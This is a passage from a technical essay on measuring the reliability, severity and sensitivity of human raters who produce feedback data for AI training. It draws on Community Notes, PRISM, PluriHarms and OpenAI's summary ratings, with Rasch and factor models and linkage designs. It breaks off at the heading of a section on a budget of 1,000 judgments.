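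In the top row of the table, every rater has a sensitivity of 1, so the formula predicts no gain from weighting, yet the error still falls by about 6 percent. This is probably because the artificial raters' errors have different standard deviations, from 0.1 to 0.4, and the raters can answer only "helpful" or "not helpful". If one note lies 0.1 above a rater's threshold for "helpful" and another lies 0.1 below it, a rater with a standard deviation of 0.1 calls the first helpful 84 percent of the time and the second 16 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the figures are 60 and 40 percent. The steadier rater's answers therefore depend far more on quality, although both raters have the same true sensitivity.

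Real Community Notes ratings have only three grades, so the same thing probably happens there. The fitted value mixes sensitivity with error, as it does for choices between two answers. The split-half results are good evidence of stable differences in how well raters tell good notes from bad, but weaker evidence that raters differ in sensitivity itself. The model uses only one rating per rater and note, so it can't estimate reproducibility separately.

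Leniency may also affect the slopes. Someone who calls 95 percent of notes helpful can't vary their ratings much with quality, so persistent leniency would keep their slope low. The researchers checked that ideology doesn't explain the stability of the slopes, but they report no such check for leniency.

### Raters choose what they rate

A volunteer who rates mostly notes on one subject will have notes on that subject in both halves of the split. Someone who follows health closely but cares little about elections will have two high slopes if they rate mostly health notes, and two low slopes if they rate mostly election notes. The test therefore can't distinguish a general trait from a response to familiar material.

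Volunteers return to the same material. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) studied ratings of notes on posts by accounts with a known party. A curve fitted to these data levels off at about 430 different authors per rater, compared with 970 when the researchers shuffled the authors at random. About 20 percent of raters supply 80 percent of all ratings, and the most active tenth are the most politically polarised. The correlation of 0.89 therefore comes from unusual people. A direct check would be to draw 30 ratings at random from each very active rater and see whether the correlation falls to 0.33.

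Politics also complicates the choice, since one ideology term may not capture every lasting disagreement. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fitted two axes of disagreement to data from June 2026. A rater who differs from others along an axis the model omits could appear insensitive in both halves of the data. Goyal and colleagues repeated some of their tests with two ideology terms and still found savings of 24 to 27 percent, but they don't report repeating the split-half test. In simulations, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that polarised notes could severely damage the quality estimates even when the raters were not polarised.

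### Stability over time

Splitting ratings from one period at random doesn't test whether a rater's sensitivity lasts. A rater might have a slope of 1.5 from May to July, then lose interest and have a slope of 0.5 from August to October. Each random half would contain ratings from both periods, so both halves would give a slope near 1 and the rater would appear stable. Comparing the first three months with the last three would reveal the change.

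The savings experiment offers weak evidence of stability over a few days, because the researchers applied earlier sensitivities to new notes. Over longer periods, behaviour can change when incentives do. In autumn 2022, Community Notes began to base permission to write notes on how well a person's ratings matched the final outcomes. Alimohammadi and colleagues followed 1,202 people who were active before and after the change. The correlation between these people's ratings and how closely their politics matched the note's fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The drop fits the paper's explanation that raters began to anticipate the consensus, although X relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time.

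The quality estimates can also change. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that 30.2 percent of the notes X displayed later lost their helpful status. Once a note was displayed, people with views like the writer's rated it more favourably and opponents rated it less favourably. A rater's slope could therefore change with the timing of their ratings, even if their standards stayed the same.

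Studies of paid crowd workers have measured accuracy over time but not sensitivity. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed workers who completed more than 100 tasks and found that each person's accuracy, judged mainly against the majority, stayed fairly constant for as long as they worked. People who became bored may have left before completing 100 tasks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined 2,571 workers who each labelled 200 small images in one session. Accuracy averaged 94.9 percent but changed considerably within the session for some workers, including two who passed the attention checks. Most paid workers may well be steady, but a single accuracy score for a whole session can hide a decline.

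### Volunteers and paid annotators

Volunteers differ from paid annotators in ways that could make their sensitivity either more or less stable. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reports that a volunteer needs an account that has been active for six months, a verified phone number and a clean record. The right to write notes depends on matching the final outcomes, so volunteers also have a reason to guess what others will say. A volunteer who guesses well will have a high slope without responding to quality directly.

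Paid annotators usually judge what the developer assigns, which reduces the problem of selection. But payment per task rewards speed, and some developers reward agreement with an expert. Sensitivity measured in paid work could therefore reflect diligence or compliance more than an ability to recognise quality.

The small number of raters per item is a larger obstacle to using the method on AI feedback. One person's rating hardly affects the quality estimate when each note has 123 ratings, but it makes up a third of the average when each output has three raters. Suppose two of the three respond to quality with a sensitivity of 1, the third answers at random, and quality and error have equal variance. The random rater's scores then have a slope of 0.43 on the average of the three, because the average includes those scores. With 123 raters, the slope would be less than 0.01. Leaving the rater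 out of the average, as Sipos and colleagues advise for tasting panels, removes this false sensitivity, but the quality estimate then rests on only two people's judgments.

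## Whether a rater's unexplained variation is random error

The assessor model and PARAFAC treat residuals as random error. Under this assumption, a rater's residuals for an output would average zero if the rater could judge it many times, forgetting each judgment before the next. Rater F's residuals would not average zero, because they came from a lasting view of what "helpful" means. Only repeated judgments of the same output by the same rater can separate such a view from random error, and most AI feedback datasets don't include them.

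### Similar items, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many responses aren't even noisy measurements of a preference, because the rater has no settled preference to report. They looked for evidence in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a set of 150 prompts ranging from harmless to dangerous. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score every prompt once, from 0 to 100, for how much harm a helpful answer would do.

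Neither dataset has planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% |

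The PluriHarms figures come from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by 90 to 100 people. The researchers expected the two prompts in four of these pairs to receive different scores. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps. On those four pairs, 106 of the score differences were larger than 15 points and in the expected direction. In at least 44 percent of the 240 inconsistencies, someone therefore noticed a real difference between the prompts.

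In each of the other three pairs, the two requests differed only in wording, so these pairs are better evidence. On these, 29 percent of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Even here, some of the difference isn't individual error. The average score for the reactor request was 80 in one wording and 65 in the other, so people on average found the first wording more alarming. PARAFAC would put a shared difference like this into the output loadings. A pair about looking for weaknesses in software shows individual variation more clearly, because its two wordings had almost the same average (48 and 49), yet 22 percent of people scored them more than 30 points apart.

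The PRISM figures are harder to interpret. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 have identical prompts but only 65 have identical answers, so about half compare different answers to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median participant was inconsistent on 56 percent of similar pairs, and an appendix gives the number of similar pairs as 43,933 instead of 683.

Most of the 43,933 pairs are probably cases where someone preferred one answer to another, and have little to do with repetition. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants wrote 27,172 messages, of which 26,673 were unique, so few were repeats. But participants scored up to four answers to each opening message and two at every later turn, which makes more than 60,000 pairs of answers to the same message.

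### The 44 identical cases

To exclude differences between answers, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were the same. This left 44 cases, in which the ratings differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. They then read each case and assigned it to one of four categories.

| Category | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
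| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 31.0 | An answer that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | An answer agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

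A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no opinion but answers because the task requires it. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same policy questions at different times were only weakly related. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, the answer about Kanye West is both balanced and evasive, and its score depends on which of these two qualities the rater notices.

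Non-attitudes and constructed preferences affect a factor model differently. A rater with a non-attitude has zero sensitivity and a large error, while a rater with constructed preferences has loadings that change from one occasion to the next. Suppose a rater's score is a weighted sum of an answer's helpfulness and caution, both measured in points above average, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on Monday and 0.3 and 0.7 on Friday. An answer 20 points above average on both qualities gets +20 on both days. An answer at −20 for helpfulness and +20 for caution gets −8 on Monday and +8 on Friday. If the weights vary evenly around the rater's usual ones, the residuals still average zero, but they are much larger for answers that are high on one quality and low on the other. If a certain wording always shifts the weights in the same direction, the residuals for that wording won't average zero.

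The 44 cases can't show how common either category is, because the researchers selected them for their large differences and didn't count the identical pairs that received similar scores. Ordinary error would also produce some large differences. If each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 8 points, about 18 percent of repeated pairs will differ by 15 points or more. Those pairs would differ by about 20 points on average, so error of that size wouldn't explain an average of 35.

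The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but generic content was one of the signs they used to identify a non-attitude. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

The scores may also not come from different occasions. From the second turn on, PRISM participants saw two answers from the same model, which could be identical. One of the prompts begins "I disagree" and comments on people who lead insurrections. The participant is unlikely to have typed this twice, and so probably saw both copies of the answer together. They might have scored the copies differently because the task seems to require a choice, or because they read only one. The three scores for the reply to "Hello" must come from at least two turns,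 but many of the other cases may not test stability over time.

### Inconsistency and lenient harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistency has a direction. For each person in PluriHarms and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of the person's scores}}$$

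A ratio near 1 means a person's scores within a theme are as scattered as their scores overall. People with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings (r = −0.65), and the half with the higher ratios averaged 13.2 points below the other half. If high ratios reflected instability, averaging would not cancel it, because the unstable raters would make every average more lenient.

However, the ratio doesn't measure reproducibility, because it compares scores for different prompts. A theme can include both mild and extreme requests, and a rater who distinguishes them well will have high variance. The limits of the scale can also produce the correlation. Suppose five prompts on a dangerous theme have true harm levels of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five other prompts have levels of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A harsh rater adds 30 to every level and a lenient one subtracts 30, but scores can't go above 100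 or below 0.

| | Harsh rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the dangerous theme | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 |
| Other scores | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 |
| Variance within the theme | 20 | 250 |
| Variance of all ten scores | 760 | 760 |
| Inconsistency ratio | 0.03 | 0.33 |

The lenient rater's ratio is more than ten times the harsh rater's, although each would give the same item the same score every time. The difference arises because the top of the scale compresses the harsh rater's scores on themes where harm is high. We don't know how much of the correlation in the real data this explains, but having raters score the same items again would avoid the problem.

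The effect on majority labels is also smaller than the headline figure of 18.6 percent. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and recorded whether most of them scored it as harmful, with a threshold of 50. Using only the half with low ratios, which removes the less consistent raters, changed the label of 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11 percent. Using only the half with high ratios changed 11 prompts. The headline figure seems to add the two together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7 percent. The less consistent half was also more lenient, so removing it would push some prompts across the threshold even if consistency had no effect. The researchers don't report how many labels change when they remove a random half.

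A developer couldn't screen these people out in advance. Age, education, politics, experience of online abuse and psychological measures barely predicted anyone's ratio.

Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection that raters were simply inattentive by pointing out that inconsistencies remain among people who passed attention checks and scored clear cases sensibly. Li and colleagues excluded the eight people who failed any of three checks, and the remaining raters gave plainly harmful prompts an average of 92 and plainly harmless ones 7. This makes persistent carelessness unlikely, but someone can pass three checks and still misread a few of 150 prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves suspect that raters hadn't read the answers properly in the four cases they call artefacts.

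They also consider whether richer noise models, with separate terms for raters and items, could account for these problems. They accept that such models might fit the data but argue that the categories need different treatment, because a developer should drop non-attitudes, which carry no information about values, but ask a better question when raters construct their preferences on the spot. This is a good reason to study the causes of error as well as its size. They add that standard noise models handle errors biased towards leniency poorly. That argument is weaker, because centring removes leniency when everyone scores the same prompts, as in PluriHarms.

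### Studies with true repeats

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small planned retest. Participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The last column below, which isn't in the study, gives approximate 95 percent intervals, calculated as if the judgments were independent.

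| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41 to 74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60 to 84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57 to 77% |

Random error would produce this pattern, because a momentary slip rarely reverses a rater's choice when the perceived difference is large. But the sample is small, and a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in six if strength had no effect.

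A repeat rate of 68 percent implies a fairly clear preference, though it may sound close to coin-tossing. If every pair is equally hard and errors are independent, someone who picks their usual favourite 80 percent of the time will make the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. By the same calculation, the slight preferences correspond to picking the favourite 71 percent of the time. The true figures may be a little higher, because participants could also answer "about the same", which counted as a failure to repeat.

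The researchers then dropped the slight preferences from their main analysis, leaving 291 of the 673 judgments that favoured one answer. This gives a cleaner test set but discards information that could be useful in training. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on that preference can be defensible.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate the similarity of pairs of answers from 1 to 5. Each person rated three pairs twice, with at least 12 other items in between and the two answers in reverse order the second time. They rated overall similarity, similarity in meaning and similarity in form, such as layout and style. The researchers measured agreement between different raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect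 agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Quality | Same score on repeat | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 0.37 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.33 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 0.61 |

No one changed a score by more than one point when repeating a rating. Different raters' scores for meaning were more than one point apart in 18.5 percent of comparisons. If people differed from themselves as much as they differ from each other, the chance of seeing no such gap in 24 repeats would be less than 1 percent. Much of the disagreement about meaning must therefore be lasting, and a model that treated all of it as random error would be wrong. Some of it probably comes from differences in severity, and the rest may come from different ideas of what makes two texts mean the same.

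Twenty-four repeats are too few to show that people judge meaning more steadily than form, and some raters may have remembered their earlier scores. The shorter interval, the different task or the different scale could also explain why these ratings look steadier than the preferences in the three-day retest.

### Rater, item or both

Several studies trace lasting disagreement to particular combinations of rater and item. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides the variation in a set of labels into parts and finds that ambiguous items alone don't account for most of it. Individual raters have stable tendencies, and certain pairs of raters consistently agree or disagree. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that how individual raters react to certain items matters more than the raters' characteristics or the items alone.

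These results concern a rater's typical view of an item. There is less evidence on how much the rater wavers around that view. In Ghafouri and colleagues' model of the inconsistency ratio, the variance was 0.036 between themes and 0.008 between people. The ratio is a poor measure of wavering, but the reworded prompts also suggest that wavering depends on the topic. Differences of more than 30 points were more common for the reactor request (24 percent) than for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs (5 percent).

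A model can allow for both sources. Let $x_{ikm}$ be the score that rater $k$ gives output $i$ on occasion $m$, and $\hat{x}_{ik}$ the prediction from the shared factors. Then

$$x_{ikm} = \hat{x}_{ik} + \delta_{ik} + e_{ikm}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(e_{ikm}) = \sigma^2 u_k h_i$$

The term $\delta_{ik}$ is the rater's lasting departure from the prediction, and $e_{ikm}$ is the error on one occasion. Its variance is a common value $\sigma^2$ multiplied by $u_k$, which is larger for erratic raters, and $h_i$, which is larger for outputs that are hard to judge. With $\sigma^2 = 100$, the standard deviations of the error might be:

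| | Clear output, $h_i = 0.25$ | Contested output, $h_i = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rater, $u_k = 0.5$ | 3.5 points | 14.1 points |
| Erratic rater, $u_k = 2$ | 7.1 points | 28.3 points |

If the steady rater re-rates only contested outputs and the erratic rater re-rates only clear ones, the steady rater will appear twice as erratic. To compare them fairly, the developer needs repeat ratings of outputs that both have judged, or a chain of shared outputs and raters that connects them. Even then, the developer can identify only ratios, as with PARAFAC's loadings.

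The formula also supports weighting judgments instead of people. If weights are inversely proportional to error variance, the erratic rater's score for the clear output should count four times as much as the steady rater's score for the contested one, assuming equal sensitivity. A single weight per person can't do this. However, the formula can't represent someone who is steady on most subjects but unsettled about one. That would require a separate variance for each combination of rater and subject, and many more repeats.

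### What self-agreement can justify

Self-agreement is attractive as a quality check because it needs no correct answer and no majority. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose it for preference data for this reason. In their model of an annotator, a careful judgment favours the first answer with probability $p$, and a careless one is a coin toss. If the annotator is careful with probability $\eta$ and judges afresh each time, the probability of making the same choice twice is

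$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\eta^2\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

An annotator who is always careful, judging pairs with $p = 0.8$, will repeat 68 percent of choices. So will an annotator who chooses between the two outputs by coin toss 40 percent of the time and is careful otherwise, if the pairs are so clear that $p = 1$. A low repeat rate is therefore evidence of carelessness only if other people repeat their judgments of the same pairs more reliably. A high rate doesn't prove quality either, as rater F and the rater who gave every output a 4 showed.

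Repeat rates also limit how accurately any model can predict a person's choices. For strong preferences in the three-day retest, the repeat rate was 73.9 percent. If errors are independent and we ignore ties, the best possible accuracy is then between 74 percent, if raters are certain about some pairs and choose at random on the rest, and 85 percent, if all pairs are equally hard. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8 percent of strong preferences, so it may already be close to the limit. Repeat rates can also help in judging questions. If nearly everyone answers a question inconsistently, the developer has reason to rewrite or drop it instead of blaming the raters.

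Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025), in *ARTICLE*, estimate self-agreement without repeated items. They aim to keep people whose views are unusual but coherent. They show a language model ten of a person's labels for offensive comments and have it predict the rest. If the predictions are poor, they treat the person as inconsistent and remove all their labels. The method doesn't compare anyone with the majority, so in principle it keeps the labels of a dissenter who has a clear standard.

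They tested it on one dataset of comments from several social networks and another of YouTube comments about US news channels. At a typical threshold, they kept about 70 percent of raters in the first dataset and 55 percent in the second. A language model then predicted what Democrats, Republicans and independents each found offensive better than it did after CrowdTruth, an existing method that scores raters partly by their agreement with others. The gain was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the first dataset and between 0.10 and 0.17 in the second. Some gain was likely in any case, because they used the same language model to select the raters and to make the predictions.

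The method also depends on the language model inferring a person's standard from ten examples. One annotator it flagged had marked one comment supporting abortion rights as offensive and another as acceptable. But the first comment criticised rioting and the second insulted the religious right, so someone who sympathised with the protesters could sincerely object only to the first. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that language models have biases and that their method can't reliably tell justified disagreement from real inconsistency. When they used two different language models to identify the less predictable half of raters, the results matched for only about three quarters of the people in the first dataset. Someone with an uncommon standard may be especially hard to predict, and the filter would then remove the kind of rater it was meant to protect. Asking flagged raters to judge some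 of the same comments again would show whether they were really inconsistent.

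## Contract annotators and the data these models need

Sensitivity is hard to measure when only a few people judge each output, but a developer who hires annotators can choose which outputs each one judges. OpenAI's summary ratings are a good test case because the annotators had more training than crowdworkers but less than a tasting panel.

### OpenAI's summary raters

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired annotators for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New recruits did paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they immediately learned which summary the researchers preferred and why. The researchers kept recruits who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' preferences often enough, and dismissed the weakest performers as the project went on.

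Annotators mostly chose between two summaries, usually with one person judging each pair. For each annotator, 10 to 20 percent of the questions came from a shared pool. On pairs that several people judged, taking the majority choice of three people raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. Excluding the annotators with the lowest agreement didn't improve the reward model.

To compare summarisation systems, 15 raters also scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Written instructions described what deserved a 1, a 4 or a 7, and a summary with any statement that was not in the article could score at most 5 for accuracy. The summaries came from 19 sources, including trained models, human writers and the first three sentences of each article.

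Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed 6,312 of these ratings. Only 371 summaries had ratings from at least two people, or about 6 percent of the summaries if each rating is a full set of four scores. Under the same assumption, about 93 percent of the cells in a table of raters by summaries are empty.

Agreement on those 371 summaries was modest. Weighted kappa was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. The researchers attribute the low values to skewed scores, as most raters gave many 7s. Suppose two raters use only 6 and 7 and agree 80 percent of the time. If each uses both scores equally often, kappa is 0.6. If each gives a 7 to 80 percent of summaries, chance would produce 68 percent agreement, and kappa falls to 0.38. A low kappa can therefore mean that the summaries were too similar to reveal differences between the raters.

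### Severity and centrality

The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for marking essays and spoken exams, estimates how harsh each rater is. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted this version:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } c)}{P(\text{score } c-1)} = \text{quality}_i - \text{difficulty}_j - \text{severity}_k - \text{threshold}_{kc}$$

Difficulty is how hard it is to get a high score on attribute $j$. The threshold is how much more quality rater $k$ requires before moving up from score $c-1$ to score $c$. Suppose a summary has a quality of 2, the attribute's difficulty and the rater's severity are both 0.5, and the threshold between 5 and 6 is zero. The right-hand side is then 1, so a rater deciding between those two scores gives a 6 with probability 0.73. For a rater with a severity of 1.5, the probability is 0.5.

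Thresholds describe centrality, the habit of keeping to the middle of the scale. Centrality looks much like low sensitivity. In the following example, three raters use a 3-point scale to score a good output of quality 2 and a bad one of quality −2. Difficulty and severity are zero. Rater L's thresholds are −1 and 1, and rater M's are −3 and 3. Rater N has L's thresholds but is less sensitive, so the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by 0.22.

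| Rater | Gives the good output 1 | Gives it 2 | Gives it 3 | Average, good output | Average, bad output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, typical | 1% | 27% | 72% | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| M, central | 0% | 73% | 27% | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| N, insensitive | 19% | 36% | 45% | 2.26 | 1.74 |

M and N have the same averages, so the assessor model would give them the same slope. But M is 55 times as likely to give a 3 to the good output as to the bad one, while N is only 2.4 times as likely. M rarely gives a 3, but a 3 from M is strong evidence of quality.

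Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's model can describe M but not N, because it gives every rater the same sensitivity. N uses the middle score more than L does, so the model would treat N as mildly central, with thresholds of about −1.45 and 1.45, and leave the rest of N's weak response in the residuals. The researchers measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds, with larger values meaning more centrality. (One sentence in their paper links avoidance of the extremes with closely spaced thresholds, but the example shows that the opposite is true.)

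Some Rasch analyses can't directly detect centrality, a rater's tendency to avoid the extremes of the scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses the same thresholds for all human raters of a set of summaries, so this tendency can be seen only in a rater's poor fit to the model.

Most of OpenAI's 15 raters had severities near zero. Three were consistently lenient and three were rather severe. Rater 10 stood out as both severe and, for many systems, strongly central. Some of the other centrality estimates come from few scores and may be noise.

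### Changed rankings

The adjustment changed which system ranked first. By average score, T5 was the best trained system, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then the larger of two models trained on human feedback. In the many-facet model, both human-feedback models ranked above T5 and above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages can lead a developer to pick the wrong system.

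This conclusion is plausible in general, but these data support it only weakly. The researchers also fitted a Rasch model without rater terms, and the larger human-feedback model had already moved up to second place in that model, so correcting for raters did not cause that part of the change. They report that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A harsh rater would then lower every system's average by a similar amount, so correcting for severity should hardly affect the order.

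The way the researchers fitted the model may explain more. They analysed each system separately, so each rater got a new severity estimate for each system. Low scores could then come from a poor system with ordinary raters or a good system with harsh ones. Each analysis needs a convention to decide between these, and the researchers don't explain how they matched the 19 scales.

A fuller model with a term for each system could have used a single scale, but they couldn't estimate it because of what they call identification issues. They give no details, but Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for software that fits these models, describes a likely cause. If a model has one term for a student called John and another for male students, the data don't determine how to divide John's ability between them. The same problem arises here because each summary comes from only one system, so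 adding a point to the system's term and subtracting a point from the quality of all its summaries changes no prediction. One remedy is to require the summary terms to average zero within each system.

### What the Rasch model leaves out

The many-facet Rasch model estimates each rater's severity and holds sensitivity fixed, whereas PARAFAC estimates each rater's sensitivity to each factor after centring has removed severity. The Rasch model also gives each output a single quality and lets attributes differ only in difficulty, so a rater who gave accurate summaries low marks for accuracy but judged coherence normally would just have large residuals.

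A single quality may be enough here, because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that the four attributes were correlated strongly enough for one factor to describe them. PARAFAC would probably also have found only one useful factor. Accuracy and coherence could still be different qualities, though. The instructions allowed raters to count the other three attributes towards overall quality, and raters may also have let a general impression affect every score (a halo effect).

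Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) add several of the missing terms in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*. Each rater has their own severity on each attribute and a discrimination, which multiplies the right-hand side of the equation as 0.22 did for rater N. Another term measures how much a rater's severity changes from one output to the next. The researchers call a rater "consistent" if this change is small, which differs from the meaning here. They estimate the change from scores on several attributes. If a rater marks one output unusually low on every attribute, the cause is probably the rater's reaction to that output. Without repeat ratings, though, they can't tell whether the rater would react the same way the next day.

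Their model also allows a score to depend on the quality of the previous output and lets discrimination change during a session, for example as raters learn or get tired. It still assumes one underlying quality per output, so it can't replace PARAFAC for raters who use separate factors differently.

### Linkage

All these models need linkage, a chain of shared outputs that connects every rater to every other. Suppose raters 1 to 3 score outputs 1 to 4, and raters 4 to 6 score outputs 5 to 8. The first group's scores average 5 and the second group's average 4. Either the first four outputs are better or the first three raters are more lenient, and we couldn't tell which by having each group score its own outputs again.

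To repair the design, the developer has all six raters score two more outputs:

| | Outputs 1 to 4, average | Outputs 5 to 8, average | Output 9 | Output 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 to 3 | 5 | – | 3 | 7 |
| Raters 4 to 6 | – | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The first group's scores for outputs 9 and 10 differ by 4 points and the second group's differ by 2, so the second group is half as sensitive. A 5 from the first group is 2 points above its score for output 9. That is equivalent to 1 point above output 9 on the second group's scale, which is a 4. The two original sets of outputs are therefore equally good on average.

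One shared output would have been misleading. With only output 9, the groups would appear equally severe, and outputs 1 to 4 would appear a point better than outputs 5 to 8. With only output 10, the second group would appear 2 points harsher, and outputs 5 to 8 would appear a point better than outputs 1 to 4.

Shavit (2026), in *Comparing Measurements of Pictorial Depth*, proves a general version of this rule for observers who each have their own zero point and unit. If each shared item connects two observers, joining $P$ separate groups takes at least $2(P-1)$ shared items, which must be well spread over the groups. Six raters who have scored no outputs in common would need 10 such items, or 20 judgments. If all six instead score the same two outputs, 12 judgments link them, as long as the outputs differ in quality. If raters differ only in severity, one common output is enough.

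These are minimum numbers for scores without error. Shavit points out that a design can be connected and still have links too weak to be useful. If the typical error in measuring the difference in severity between two raters is 0.5 points per link, it is 1 point across a chain of four independent links.

Collecting many scores doesn't guarantee that the raters are linked. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes compares designs for four raters and ten examinees. One design is connected because all four raters score the same examinee. Another has more scores but splits the raters into two unconnected pairs. In a real writing exam with 18 raters, one rater had scored two essays from each colleague's share. Without that rater, the others would have formed three unconnected groups.

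Raters can be connected even when no two of them score the same piece of work. *Judging Plans and Facets* describes an exam in which 32 people each wrote three essays for 12 judges. Having every judge score every essay takes 1,152 ratings, but one rating per essay, 96 in total, is enough to connect the judges. This works because the model gives each person a single ability for all three essays. Doing the same with AI feedback would mean assuming that all of a system's answers are equally good, which is rarely true.

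The raters in OpenAI's summary data may be linked by too few shared summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish consider the overlap sufficient, but the 371 shared summaries are spread over 19 systems, which leaves only about 20 for each system's separate analysis. If all 15 raters scored a system and the pairs of raters sharing each summary were random, then with 20 shared summaries there would be about a 60 percent chance that at least one rater shared none with anyone else.

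The choice of shared outputs also matters. If every rater gives a summary the top score, the scores show that it is good enough for all of them but almost nothing about who is harsher. This is a risk when raters give as many 7s as OpenAI's did. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* recommends a large shared set that covers the whole scale. For spoken English exams, *Strengthening the Ties That Bind* found that six or fewer recordings scored by every rater could provide at least minimal linkage.

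Crowd work can have good linkage if researchers plan for it. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of 50,070 social media comments from 11,143 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker judged 26 comments, six of them from a common reference set that ranged from supportive to genocidal. The other 20 came in small groups that the researchers assigned at random to several workers. This design linked all the workers through shared comments and ensured that each worker saw the full range.

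The severity estimates had a reliability of 0.94, compared with about 0.5 for the sensitivity estimates of Community Notes raters with 20 to 50 ratings. Severity is easier to measure, and each worker answered ten questions about every comment. With a good reference set, researchers can also add raters later. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate 70 reference comments that each had more than 200 human ratings, to compare the models' severity with people's.

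### What each estimate needs

| Estimate | Data it needs | What happens without them |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | One connected network of shared outputs | Harsh raters look like raters with poor outputs |
| Sensitivity | Shared outputs that differ widely in quality | Low sensitivity looks like a narrow range of outputs |
| Reproducibility | Hidden repeats by the same rater | Momentary slips and lasting views look the same |
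| Consistency on separate factors | Several attributes, and outputs that are good on some but not others | Opposite errors on two factors can cancel |

A hidden repeat is an output shown to a rater again on another day, mixed in with new ones so that the rater is unlikely to recognise it. Measuring a rater's error still takes many repeats. If errors are normally distributed, the estimate of their standard deviation is typically off by 16 percent with 20 repeated outputs and by 10 percent with 50. The retests described earlier were too small to compare individual raters.

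Shared outputs should also appear throughout a project, not only during training. In an early version of OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters gave scores from 1 to 10, but their scores drifted as they adjusted to new samples from the changing model. A reference output repeated every week would help show whether the raters or the model had changed. In the later version, the labelling company mixed items with known answers into the ordinary work, and five people answered 5 percent of the questions.

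Asking raters to judge more attributes doesn't help if all their ratings reflect the same impression. To learn whether raters treat accuracy and style differently, a developer needs some answers that are accurate but clumsy and some that are elegant but wrong, and may have to write them.

### A budget of 1,000 judgments

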